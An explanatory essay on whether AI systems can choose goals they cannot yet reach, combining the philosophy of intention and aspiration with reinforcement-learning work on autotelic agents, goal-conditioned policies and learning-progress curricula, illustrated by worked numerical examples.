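# Can an AI system set itself goals it does not yet have the means to attain?

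## Goals, means and objectives: what the question asks

People often take up goals that they cannot yet reach. A child who cannot do a handstand sees an older girl do one and decides that she will do one too. She practises against a wall for some weeks, asks a cousin for advice, and eventually stays up. Can an artificial intelligence (AI) system also choose an outcome that it cannot yet bring about and then work towards it? Answering this draws on philosophy, the mathematics of learning, and experiments with programs that play games, control robots or write text.

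The child chose her own goal, the handstand, and it exceeds her competence, which is the probability that she reaches the goal when she tries with her present abilities. Either fact could hold without the other. If a gym teacher had set the handstand as homework, it would be just as far beyond her, but the teacher would have chosen it. If she decided to hop to the garden gate, which she does every day, she would be choosing a goal that requires no new ability. For an AI system, whether a goal exceeds its competence and who chose the goal are therefore separate questions, and evidence on one does not answer the other.

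### Goals and their tests

A goal is a state of affairs that a system organises its behaviour to bring about, with some test of whether the system has reached it. For the child, the goal is to be upside down on her hands, and the test is whether her feet stay up without the wall. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of learning programs that generate their own goals, starts from a definition in psychology by Elliot and Fryer. They define a goal as a mental representation of something in the future, combined with a commitment to approach or avoid it. The commitment rules out idle wishes, so a child who pictures herself doing a handstand and then goes back to her comic does not have the goal of doing one.

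For machines, Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z_g, R_g), where z_g is a compact description of the goal and R_g is a function that measures progress towards it. For a robot in a maze, the description might be a pair of coordinates, and the function might return 1 whenever the robot is within some small distance of them and 0 otherwise. The function doesn't depend on whether the robot can find its way there. The robot's actions come from a separate component, the policy, which maps each situation to an action or to probabilities of actions. A robot can therefore have a clear goal and a working test of success even if its policy is useless.

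A goal can specify how something is done as well as the end state. *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) represents goals as small computer programs that run over a record of behaviour and return a score. One such goal might be to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The paper also mentions Gareth Wild, who set himself the goal of parking in every space of one grocery store's car park. This goal was self-set, meaning that the system (in this case a man) picked or composed it itself and nobody assigned it. It was probably within his competence, though, because anyone who can drive can park in a space, and finishing the whole set presumably took patience more than any new skill.

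### Objectives, rewards and plans

A fixed objective is a standard of success that comes from designers or training and that the system does not alter, such as winning for a chess program. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error, designers usually express the objective through a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to outcomes. Training pushes the program towards behaviour that makes the total of these numbers large. Sutton and Barto (2018) give several examples in their classic textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. A robot that collects empty drink cans might get +1 for each can, and a robot in a maze might get −1 for every time step before it escapes. A chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end, so its total for a game equals the result.

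Sutton and Barto also state the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. If "goal" meant only that, most reinforcement learners could not choose their own goals, because designers write their reward functions. But the field also uses the word for concrete accomplishments such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes both uses and calls the reward-maximising definition limiting. It adds that, if the reward hypothesis holds for people, evolution shaped our reward signals over millions of years. On that view, the child did not choose whatever makes handstands attractive to her, but we still readily say that she chose the handstand as her goal.

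Distinguishing "objective" from "goal" avoids confusion. The drink-can robot has a fixed objective, to collect cans. It may also have a goal at a given moment, such as reaching the far corridor, and one can ask whether the robot picked that goal.

Planning is working out a course of action by considering possible future situations, as a chess player does when she thinks through the replies to a capture. A planner normally starts with a goal and looks for means to attain it. This search often produces subgoals, which are goals that a system adopts because reaching them helps it reach another goal. For example, a chess player tries to control the centre of the board because doing so helps her win. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a philosophical paper on the motivation of advanced AI, Bostrom (2012) imagines a machine whose only final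 goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

The difference matters in practice. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding a chess program for subgoals, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might learn to take them even when doing so loses the game. Bostrom expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns more, but he thinks it has a reason to keep its final goals, with exceptions such as when other parties care what those goals are. So a change of subgoal is weak evidence that a system sets its own goals. The system worked out the new subgoal itself, but it did so to serve a higher goal that somebody else may have supplied.

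### Four ways of lacking the means

The child lacks a skill. She knows what a handstand is and roughly how people do it, and she has grass to practise on, but she does not yet have the arm strength or balance. She can gain these through practice, which tends to work gradually.

By contrast, someone holding a sliding-block puzzle for the first time can easily make each move but does not know which moves to make or in what order. He lacks a plan, which he may get by searching, reasoning or asking. He can then succeed all at once, without getting any better at moving the blocks.

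A third person has baked the same cake fifty times but cannot bake it today because she has no eggs. She lacks a resource. An AI system might similarly lack computing time, data, money, or permission to open a file, and the remedy is to acquire the missing resource or wait.

Finally, the goal may be impossible. In chess, a king and a single bishop cannot checkmate a lone king, however well anyone plays.

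In practice these cases are often hard to tell apart, because the attempt fails in all of them. Suppose a robot keeps failing to fetch a cup from a high shelf. It may control its arm badly. It may not have discovered that it could climb on a box, or there may be no box in the room. Or the shelf may be too high to reach however the robot arranges the boxes. Telling these explanations apart requires further attempts or knowledge of the room.

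The question about AI systems concerns missing skills, plans and resources, since a system could in principle acquire these. A system can also direct its efforts at something impossible, as people did for centuries when they tried to square the circle, but no effort will make it attainable. Impossible goals matter for the design of learning programs because a learner that always chose the goals at which it failed most would spend all its time on them. Colas and colleagues say that a self-directed learner in a realistic environment has to cope with impossible interactions, as well as trivial ones and ones whose results are random, so that practice brings no progress.

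### Three tests

A system has set itself a goal it does not yet have the means to attain only if it selected the goal, had a success rate at or near zero when it did so, and then organised its efforts around the goal, including efforts to gain the means it lacked.

The requirement that a system select its own goals excludes goals given in an instruction and goals that engineers wrote into the program. Having many goals does not meet this requirement. In standard multi-goal reinforcement learning, as Colas and colleagues describe it, a program learns to reach a range of goals, but engineers define the range and provide a reward function for each goal. Their survey reserves the word "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for learners that generate or select their own goals.

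Autotelic learners, which set their own goals, do so to varying degrees. In the simplest ones, designers supply the format for describing goals, the range of possible goals and the tests of success, and the learner only picks which goal to try next. More advanced ones also learn some of the parts that designers would otherwise supply. Designers usually also write the selection rule, which determines how a system chooses among possible goals, such as "try whatever you have lately been improving at".

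The answer can also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Colas and colleagues give the example of Agent57, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that picks, at the start of each training episode, how to balance the rewards its task supplies against internally generated ones. Its designers did not describe this as choosing a goal. Colas and colleagues point out that if one treats the balance as a goal, and counts the mechanism that picks it as part of the agent, the same algorithm becomes autotelic. It is therefore more useful to know what the designers left open and what they settled in advance than to know only that a system selects its goals.

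The success-rate test measures what the system could do when it took up the goal. The child's ability to do handstands by the end of the summer is not evidence of what she could do in May, so the test needs a record of many attempts from around the time the goal was adopted. If a program fails 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent requires about 300 straight failures. The test requires a rate near zero, rather than exactly zero, because beginners sometimes succeed by luck.

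The test of effort excludes mere announcements. A program might pick a line at random from a list of unsolved problems in mathematics and print it as "my goal". One could loosely say that the program selected the problem, and it certainly cannot solve it. But the program then stops, or does exactly what it would have done with any other line from the list. The child, however, practises against the wall because she wants to do a handstand, and she would be doing something else if she had settled on whistling. This suggests checking whether a machine's choice of goal affects what it practises, what information it seeks and what tools it tries to get. Philosophical accounts of agency disagree on whether a system that passes all three tests is also an agent.

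### Assigned and self-set goals

Crossing the question of competence with the question of choice gives four cases.

| | Within present competence | Beyond present competence |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | A route-finding program receives an address and finds the way there | An untrained chess program, whose designers have made winning its objective |
| Self-set | A child decides to hop to the garden gate, as she does every day | A child decides to do a handstand before she can do one |

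The untrained chess program shows why the rows and the columns need separate evidence. Before training, its moves are close to random and it loses to any competent player. Its designers, not the program, made winning its goal when they wrote the +1 and the −1. As the program learns, for instance by playing against itself, it moves from the right-hand column to the left, but it stays in the same row however strong it gets.

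Taken alone, the untrained program arguably has no goal under the definition above, because its moves are not yet organised around winning or anything else. Only the training procedure, which alters the program after each batch of games, has any direction. The table makes sense if "the system" means the program together with its training procedure. This is usually the sensible unit for a learning system, because the efforts to gain the ability take place in training. Whichever unit is used, the designers chose the objective.

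## Whether anyone can aim at what they cannot yet do

The handstand example assumes that a person can adopt a goal before she can reach it. People ordinarily talk this way, but several philosophers have held that a person can choose or intend to do something only if she thinks she can do it. On their views, the child in May only wishes to do a handstand, or intends something more modest, such as practising.

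### Wishing and choosing

In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes deliberate choice from wish, which closely resembles it. People can sensibly wish for the impossible, such as never dying, but anyone who claimed to choose it would seem silly. They can also wish for things that do not depend on them, such as an athlete's victory, but they choose only what they think they could bring about by their own efforts. Aristotle adds that wish is concerned more with goals, and choice with the means to them. For example, people wish to be healthy and choose the actions that will make them healthy.

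On this view, the child seems to wish for the handstand and choose to practise. Aristotle connects wishes to choices through deliberation. Someone who deliberates starts from the end and works back through the means until he reaches something he can do himself. If he meets an impossibility on the way, such as a need for money he cannot get, he gives up. Help from friends counts as possible, since he can set it in motion. The child can work back from the handstand to steps she can take, because she can kick up against the wall this afternoon and ask her cousin for advice. Aristotle might still decline to say that she chooses the handstand, but her wish leads to steps she can choose, unlike the wish never to die.

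Immanuel Kant drew a similar line some two thousand years later. In *General Introduction to the Metaphysic of Morals* (1797), he calls a desire an act of choice if the person is conscious that their action has the power to produce its object, and a wish if they are not. The test therefore depends on what the person is aware of. Suppose two children are equally bad at handstands, and one feels sure she can learn to do them while the other has no idea. On a literal reading, the confident child chooses and the doubtful one wishes, even if both do the same exercises for the same number of weeks. One could soften this awkward result by letting "consciousness of the power" include the thought that one's efforts might well work.

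Kant saw a use for acting without assurance of success. In *Kant's Critique of Judgement*, he defends his definition of desire as a being's capacity to cause things by representing them to itself. Critics had objected that mere cravings cause nothing. Kant answers that even someone who longs to undo the past is straining to cause what she longs for, though she knows she cannot. He suggests that human nature includes such vain desires because people commonly learn what they can do only by trying. If they applied their powers only after making sure these were adequate, the powers would remain largely unused. The child cannot find out by reflection whether her arms will hold her in a handstand, and if she waited until she knew, she would probably never start.

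Kant also offers a way to tell willing from idle wishing. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argues that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in his control, so far as reason decides what he does. Kant thinks this follows simply from what willing is, because to will something as one's own effect is already to think of oneself as causing it, and so as using means. His example is dividing a line into two equal parts. We know from geometry that this requires drawing two arcs from the endpoints. A person who knows this, and fully wills to divide the line, also wills to draw the arcs.

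Suppose a child says she is going to do handstands, knows that this takes practice, and has a wall free every afternoon but never uses it. By this standard, she either does not really will the handstand or is being irrational. Her present lack of balance doesn't count against her, because the principle does not require her to will anything outside her control. The principle applies most easily to someone who already knows the means. A natural extension covers someone who wants to divide a line but has never learned the construction. That person must will to find out how, if finding out is in their control.

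### Whether intending requires believing

Recent philosophers have mostly discussed the question in terms of intention. Intending to do something means having settled on doing it, whereas a person can want to go to the cinema and also want to stay at home. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who intends to do something must believe that she will do it. If she must, the child cannot intend to do the handstand while she doubts that she will ever manage one.

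H. P. Grice defended a belief condition of this kind in his lecture *Intention and Uncertainty* (1971). He argued that, in the strict sense of the word, a person intends to do something only if he is sure that he will do it. In his example, a man tells a friend that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then mentions that he may be in prison by that evening because the police want to question him in the afternoon. The friend complains that he should have said so to begin with, or said only that he hoped to go, and Grice agrees. Lotteries give the view some support, since few people would say that someone with a one-in-a-million ticket intends to win, however much she wants the money.

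Grice thought that a person is entitled to be sure of her own future actions because she infers what she will do from the fact that she now wills it. David Velleman's *Practical Reflection* (1989) instead treats an intention as a belief about one's own conduct that helps to make itself true. People want to understand what they are doing, so they are inclined to do what they expect of themselves. Someone who has decided to walk to the shop expects to walk there, and the expectation helps to make her go. This account works well for actions that a person can perform once she is motivated to. It works less well for handstands, because expecting to balance does not give her the ability to balance. Velleman allows that people act with goals they doubt they will attain, but he reserves "intention", in the sense that interests him, for what they have decided will happen.

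The best-known case against the belief condition comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson's *Intending* (1978). He imagines pressing hard as he writes to make ten legible carbon copies, which people once made by stacking sheets of paper with inked sheets between them. The pressure may not reach the bottom of the stack, so he neither knows nor confidently believes that he is succeeding. Yet if he is in fact producing ten legible copies, he is certainly doing so intentionally. In Davidson's other example, a man writes his will to provide for his children, but may doubt until his death whether he has managed it.

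Davidson admits that the people in these examples are already acting, so the examples do not strictly prove anything about an intention that someone has not begun to carry out. But he finds it hard to believe that the difference matters. The man making his will intends to secure his children's welfare and is acting to do so. If he can doubt that he is now doing what he intends, he can surely doubt that he will do it.

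A defender of Grice could say that the writer intends only to *try* to make ten copies. Davidson objects that people would more naturally say he is trying to make them and intends to make them. Another defence is to treat the intention as conditional, so that the concert-goer intends to go if he is not in prison. Davidson replies that nobody could list all the conditions, since the man also won't go if he changes his mind, falls ill, or if any of countless other things happens. Some intentions really are conditional, such as intending to leave a party early if the music is too loud, but there the loud music is a reason for leaving. Being unable to leave is no reason for or against leaving, so "if I can" adds nothing to what one intends. Likewise, if the child says "I'm going to do a handstand if I turn out to be able to", she is telling her listener about her doubts without changing what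 she intends.

Davidson also explains why the belief condition looks plausible. Someone who says "I intend to come" normally gives the hearer grounds for expecting her, so if she is sincere, she believes that she will come. He thinks this belief is tied to stating the intention, because stating it gives a kind of assurance that a person who keeps her intention to herself does not give. He adds that the reasons for an intention usually differ from the reasons for a belief. The child intends to do a handstand because handstands look marvellous, which is no evidence that she will manage one.

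The carbon-copy example is less decisive than it looks, because the writer can try again. If the ninth sheet comes out blank, he can press harder the next time, so he may doubt this attempt while believing that he will have his ten copies by the evening. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of success on each independent try has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 tries. The will is the better counterexample in this respect, because its author cannot come back and check the result.

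The dispute continues. *Uncertainty and Intention* (2023) observes that people who say "I will go to the store" typically express both an intention and a belief, then considers what they express with "I will probably go to the store". It concludes that one of two popular claims must be false: that intending to do something implies believing one will do it, or that intending to do it commits one to doing it. If the child is committed to her handstand but can honestly say only that she will "probably" do it, that is a reason to give up the claim about belief.

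Even Grice's strict condition allows for goals beyond present competence, because it requires the person to believe only that she *will* succeed. The child can be certain that she would fall over if she tried a handstand this afternoon and equally certain that she will be able to do one by August, perhaps because every older girl in her street has learned the same way. The condition is a problem only for someone who also doubts that she will learn.

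It helps to distinguish doubting that one will succeed from believing that one will fail. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman treats it as irrational to intend something while believing that one will not do it, but he sees nothing wrong in principle with intending it while having no belief either way. Davidson similarly says that being reasonably sure of failure may "baffle" an intention, whereas simple uncertainty need not. This seems right for a child trying to do a handstand. She can intend to do one while thinking "I might get it, I might not", but if she became convinced that she never would, it would be odd for her to keep saying she intended to.

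### Trying for two targets

Another of Bratman's arguments affects the question because it separates trying from intending. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), he argues against what he calls the Simple View, that a person does something intentionally only if she intends to do it.

He starts with a video game in which a player steers a missile towards a target. The game is hard and the player doubts he will hit the target, but he tries to, and this time he succeeds through skill, so he hits it intentionally. The Simple View implies that he intended to hit it, which sounds fine. Next, the player, who is ambidextrous, plays two separate games at once, one with each hand. If he hits a target, he again does so intentionally, and one can still say he intended to hit each of them, since he could in principle hit both.

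Now suppose the two games are linked. Hitting either target ends both games, but if both missiles are about to strike at the same moment, both games shut down and he hits neither. There is a reward for hitting a target, and the player, knowing all this, decides that playing both games is worth the risk of a shutdown. To see why this could be sensible, suppose he has an independent 30 per cent chance at each target. Playing one game gives him a 30 per cent chance of the reward. Playing both gives him a 42 per cent chance that exactly one missile is on course, which is already better, and a further 9 per cent chance that both are, in which case he still wins unless they arrive together.

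If the player hits target 1, as he was trying to, he does so intentionally, so on the Simple View he intended to hit it. His attitude to target 2 was the same, so he must have intended to hit that as well. But he knew that he could not hit both, and it is irrational to intend two things that one knows cannot both happen. This matters to Bratman, who thinks of people as planning agents, because a person cannot build a plan around two incompatible outcomes. Yet the player has done nothing irrational. Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither target in particular, although he tried for both and hit one intentionally. Saying that he intended to hit just one of them does not rescue the Simple View, since, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out, it is unclear which one that would be.

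Some philosophers reject the premise about irrationality and think a person may reasonably intend each of two incompatible ends if doing so improves her chances of getting what she wants. But if Bratman is right, a person can organise skilled effort around an outcome, check whether she has reached it and achieve it on purpose, without intending it in the sense that matters for planning. Each target is then one of the player's goals, in the sense used here, but he intends neither. The case doesn't show that people can aim at things far beyond their abilities, because this player is good at the game.

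### Committing oneself against the odds

Richard Holton's *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008) describes the linked games differently. An intention is partial, in his sense, if it is one of two or more alternative intentions a person has for achieving the same end. Someone locked out of her flat might intend to try the back window, ring her flatmate and, if all else fails, pay a locksmith. Each of these is a partial intention, and she may doubt that any one of them will work. Holton pairs the idea with partial belief, in which a person treats both success and failure as real possibilities. The player can then rationally have a partial intention to hit each target, because partial intentions that serve the same end need not all be achievable together.

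Holton's account describes people with several options very well, but it is less help with someone who has only one. An intention is partial when the person has alternatives, and a low chance of success does not by itself make it partial. If the child wants to do a handstand and nothing else would do, her intention to learn one is not partial in Holton's sense, however poor her prospects are.

In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), Berislav Marušić discusses people who commit themselves despite evidence that they may well fail, for example by resolving to give up smoking or promising to spend their life with someone. A smoker may know that many people who resolve to stop start again. If she predicts her own behaviour from the statistics, it seems that she cannot sincerely resolve to stop. Marušić argues that she need not treat the question as one of prediction. If it is up to her whether she smokes,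 and she has good reason to stop, she can rationally believe that she will, even though an observer with the same evidence should doubt it.

One objection is that this licenses wishful thinking. Marušić replies that a person who treats her own future choices as facts to be forecast is evading responsibility for them. This reply has some force for smoking, because the difficulty is mostly in sticking with a decision, and the smoker could decline each cigarette. It doesn't apply as easily to the handstand, because in May the child can't choose to balance in the way she can choose to go out to the wall. Marušić's argument could justify her in believing that she will keep practising through a dull week in June, but she still needs ordinary evidence that practice will be enough.

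In *Grit* (2019), Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul argue that people often abandon long projects because they lose confidence that further effort will succeed, so perseverance depends partly on how a person handles evidence. A gritty person treats setbacks as evidence, but she requires more of it than an onlooker would before she concludes that she will fail. Morton and Paul think this can be rational, since evidence often leaves some latitude about when to change one's mind, and someone who revised her expectations after every setback would finish very little. It can also be irrational. In particular, they note that such a policy may suit people badly when they are very poor or face oppression, because spending years on something that fails is harder for them to recover from.

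A child who has tried a handstand twenty times and fallen every time has good evidence that she cannot do one today. She has much weaker evidence that she won't be able to do one in August, because those attempts were also practice, which may improve her ability. That evidence gets stronger if she practises for two months and stays up no longer than she did at the start.

### Values one does not yet grasp

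The child at least knows what a handstand is and why she wants to do one. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who do not yet fully grasp the value of what they are seeking. One of her examples is a student who takes a music class to learn to appreciate classical music, which she doesn't yet enjoy much. The student could name a reason that already moves her, such as a good grade, but if the grade were all she cared about, she could stop listening when the course ended. She cannot yet act on a music lover's reason either, because she does not hear in the music what a music lover hears.

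Callard says such a person acts on a "proleptic" reason, one that anticipates a reason she does not yet have. The student has some sense that the music is worth more than she can now appreciate, and she treats her present motives as stand-ins. Callard distinguishes this from ambition, in which someone pursues a good whose value she already grasps, perhaps on a very large scale. The child with the handstand is ambitious in this sense.

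Some object that people cannot acquire values through their own efforts. If a student's new love of music follows from what she valued before, she has only worked out the consequences of her old values. If it does not, it seems to be something that happened to her. Callard reverses the usual order of explanation, making sense of the student's present efforts as attempts to live up to a standard set by the person she is trying to become. This fits how such students often talk about themselves, though a sceptic could reply that a person who does not yet exist cannot guide anyone, and that the real guidance comes from teachers and friends who already love the music.

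Aspiration also makes success harder to test for. The child can tell she has succeeded when her feet stay up without the wall. The music student might begin with a crude test, such as staying awake through a whole symphony, and discover after a year that it had little to do with appreciation. She has to improve the test as she learns. Her goal is therefore less definite than the child's, although both may work equally hard.

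### Intending to become able

One way to reconcile the strict views with ordinary speech is to say that the child intends to become able to do a handstand and only hopes for the handstand itself. This resembles Aristotle's distinction between wishing for a goal and choosing what leads to it, and it meets Grice's requirement as long as she is confident that she will become able to do one.

The division works quite well for the handstand. The child knows roughly what learning to do one involves, because other children have done it and her cousin can describe the stages. She can intend to practise for ten minutes each afternoon and be nearly certain that she will. If she never gets her feet off the wall for more than a second, she has still carried out her intention, although her hope has been disappointed.

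This division between intending and hoping has two difficulties. The child might also fail to become able to do a handstand, so if doubt rules out intending the handstand, it may rule out intending to become able too. She would then intend only to practise. Her hope also differs from ordinary hope. A person can hope for good weather without doing anything about it, but the child's hope guides which exercises she does, when she moves away from the wall and what she asks her cousin. A hope that directs a person's efforts in this way is very close to what people ordinarily call an aim, so the division may preserve the strict use of "intend" without changing much about what the child is doing.

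A goal beyond someone's present abilities is hard to explain as an intention to acquire the missing skills when nobody knows what those skills are. Andrew Wiles was ten when he found Fermat's Last Theorem in a library book and wanted to prove it. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and mathematicians had tried and failed to prove it for over three centuries. Wiles could not have intended to acquire the skills he would need, except under an empty description such as "whatever it takes", because no one could have told him what they were. He tried some elementary methods as a teenager and later put the problem aside. In 1986 he learned that Kenneth Ribet had shown that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, on which Wiles was by then an expert. He dropped most of his other research and worked on the conjecture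 for seven years. The proof he announced in 1993 contained a gap, which he closed a year later with the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

At ten, Wiles could at most have intended to keep looking for a workable approach. This differs from a daydream because he would act on such an approach if one appeared. On Kant's principle, someone who wills an end will take up an indispensable means once he knows of it and has it in his control. In 1963 nobody could have checked whether Wiles would do this, because there was no such means to offer him. One was available by 1986, and he changed his work almost at once.

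## How choosing a goal differs from planning for a fixed objective

Engineers who build a learning program have to write down what counts as success. Comparing these definitions can show which parts of the mathematics differ between a planner that pursues a fixed objective and a program that picks its own goals.

### One reward function

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning problem as a Markov decision process, which Colas and colleagues write as M = {S, A, T, ρ₀, R} in their survey of autotelic agents. For a robot in a maze, S is the set of states, such as all the positions the robot can occupy, and A is the set of actions, such as a step in each of four directions. T is the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. On a slippery floor, a step north might work nine times in ten and otherwise leave the robot where it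 was. ρ₀ gives the probability of each starting position. R is the reward function, which assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to a move from state s to state s′ by action a. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, earlier events don't affect the transition probabilities or rewards.

Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards add less to the total that the program tries to maximise. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away adds about 0.35.

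A planner knows T, or learns an approximation of it, and searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. According to *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025), researchers working in this setting often treat highly rewarding states as end goals, and states likely to lead to a high total reward as subgoals. If the only reward in a maze is at the exit, the exit is the end goal. The last junction before it might be a subgoal, which matters only because R assigns a reward to the exit.

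### Making the goal an input

Goal-conditioned learning replaces the single reward function with one for each goal. The policy Π(s, z_g) → a takes the state s and a description z_g of the current goal, and returns an action a. From the same spot in the maze, the robot might turn left if its goal is the north-east corner and right if its goal is the south-west corner.

Each goal keeps its own test of success. The test of being close enough to a target, for instance, is

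R_g(s) = 1 if D(φ(s), z_g) < δ, and 0 otherwise.

φ(s) picks out the features of the state that the goal concerns, D measures the distance between those features and the target, and δ is a small margin of error. The margin is necessary because a robot moving through continuous space has no chance of stopping at exactly the right point, as *Probabilistic Curriculum Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. A goal can also leave some features open. For a robot whose position has three coordinates, x, y and z, a goal might fix x and z and allow any value of y.

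*Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Portelas and colleagues, 2017) does not assume that every goal that can be tested for success is achievable. Its learner starts without information about which goals are easy, hard or impossible.

The remaining component is the selection rule, which picks the goal. Colas and colleagues model the autotelic problem by removing R from the list, which leaves {S, A, T, ρ₀}, a world with no built-in standard of success. In each cycle, the learner observes the starting state, picks a goal with its selection rule, follows its policy, and records what happens. It then scores the record with the goal's test and updates both the policy and the selection rule.

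Because the learner holds the tests itself, it can also score an old record against a goal it was not pursuing at the time, which is called hindsight learning. Forestier and colleagues describe a learner that tries to push an object to the right but pushes it to the left. The learner can still use the failed attempt as an example of how to push the object left. An ordinary reinforcement learner cannot do this because it receives rewards for its moves but has no access to the function that produces those rewards.

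### Learning progress as a formula

Many selection rules favour goals at which the learner is improving. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, write C_i(t) for the learner's competence at goals of kind i at time t, and define learning progress as its rate of change:

LP_i = dC_i/dt.

The learner cannot observe its progress directly, so it reserves some attempts for testing itself. It estimates progress by subtracting its success rate over the previous l tests from its success rate over the latest l tests. If it succeeded in 6 of its last 20 tests and 4 of the 20 before those, its estimated progress is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. Such estimates are noisy, since two runs of 20 attempts will often differ by two successes even when the learner's skill hasn't changed.

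With N kinds of goal, the probability of selecting kind i is

p_i = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP_i| / (|LP_1| + … + |LP_N|).

Here ε is the share of choices made at random. The learner divides the rest among the kinds of goal in proportion to its progress on each. The bars mean that only the size of the change counts, so the learner also practices skills that are getting worse.

Other rules favour goals with middling success rates, and some methods for training language models similarly reward the writer of a task according to how often the task is solved. Colas and colleagues point out in their survey that a middling rate can mislead. A robot that tries to make a coin land heads will succeed half the time forever, so the goal looks moderately difficult even though there is nothing to learn and the robot's learning progress is zero apart from noise.

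### Three goals and a hundred attempts

Suppose a robot arm can attempt three goals with some cubes. It nearly always succeeds in pushing a cube, it is getting better at lifting one, and it has never stacked one on another. Its designers have assigned a value to pushing and stacking but not to lifting.

| Goal | Success rate a while ago | Success rate now | Learning progress | Value of each success |
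|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: push | 95% | 95% | 0 | 1 |
| B: lift | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0 |
| C: stack | 0% | 0% | 0 | 3 |

The arm has 100 attempts. If the planner uses them all on A, the expected reward is 100 × 0.95 × 1 = 95. If it uses them all on C with the arm's current skill, the reward is zero. But suppose that 20 unrewarded attempts at lifting would raise the arm's success rate at stacking to 50 per cent. The expected reward from the remaining attempts would then be 80 × 0.5 × 3 = 120, so the planner should have the arm train first.

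The planner therefore uses a fifth of its attempts on lifting, which has no value in itself, to reach an outcome it has never achieved. This is better than continuing to push only if the 20 attempts at lifting raise the success rate at stacking above about 40 per cent. If the planner had only 50 attempts in all, pushing would be better, since it would yield 47.5 and training first would yield 45. The planner must also correctly predict that lifting helps with stacking.

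A program that chooses goals by learning progress also practises lifting. If it makes a fifth of its choices at random, it picks B about 87 per cent of the time and A and C about 7 per cent each. It doesn't need to predict anything about stacking, and it would do the same if nobody had put a value on stacking or if lifting led to nothing else.

An observer might find it hard to tell the two programs apart during the first 20 attempts, but changing the values would reveal the difference. If the designers cut the value of stacking from 3 to 1, training first would yield only 40, and the planner would go back to pushing. The other program would keep lifting because its selection rule does not use the values.

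Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward function to a sentence whose meaning is the order in which it ranks policies. Doubling all the values in the table changes the numbers but not the meaning, since training first still beats pushing, by 240 to 190. The two programs' standards differ in meaning because they rank policies differently. The planner's standard ranks a hundred attempts at pushing above a hundred at lifting, which earn nothing, while learning progress ranks lifting higher for as long as the arm is improving at it.

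However, a ranking does not show who chose it. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, distinguish between subjective goals, where the learner holds the preferences, and objective goals, where a designer holds them and the learner serves them. Their main theorem about when rewards can express preferences covers both cases, so the mathematical form of a goal does not show whether the system set it. Working towards something beyond its competence does not show this either, since the planner does that too. The planner and the goal-chooser differ in where their standard of success comes from.

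The two approaches can also work badly together. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) analyses which task a learner should practise next if somebody has given each task a weight. The value of practising a task is the sum of three parts: its own expected improvement times its weight, the weighted improvement it brings to other tasks immediately, and the weighted improvement it makes possible later. In the example, lifting has no weight, so the first part is zero and all its value comes from its effects on stacking. A simpler rule that only multiplied each goal's own progress by its weight would score all three goals at zero and give no basis for choosing between them.

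Pappalardo and colleagues try to supply the missing forecast by asking a large language model, before training starts, which tasks are likely to help with which others. They tested this on 256 goals, described in words, in the game Craftax. When the learner had a single target task, the method made substantial progress on targets where selecting tasks by learning progress alone made little or none. The improvement shows how much a planner gains from knowing which tasks help with others, but the targets were still assigned rather than chosen by the learner.

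### Whether choosing a goal reduces to pursuing one

A sceptic can argue that the goal-choosing program is also a planner. Its situation can be described with a larger state, x = (s, g, h), where s is the state of the world, as before, g is the current goal, and h is the state of the learner, including its policy and its record of successes and failures. The actions now include picking a goal as well as moving the arm. The transition function covers learning too, because it gives the probability that a round of practice turns one h into another. The reward for each choice of goal is the learning progress that follows it. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with one fixed reward function. The selection rule is part of the policy for maximising that reward, and lifting cubes is a subgoal, like the junction in the maze.

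Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) had already described most of this construction in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*. They split the learner into a student, which practises tasks, and a teacher, which chooses them. For the teacher, the state is the student's entire state, an action is a choice of task, and the reward is the change in the student's score on that task since it last practised it. If the score for lifting goes from 0 to 0.2, then 0.3, then 0.6, the rewards are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, which sum to the final score of 0.6. Over all tasks, the teacher's total reward is the sum of the final scores. A system that perfectly maximised learning progress would therefore be pursuing a definite objective, the highest possible total score across the listed tasks by the end.

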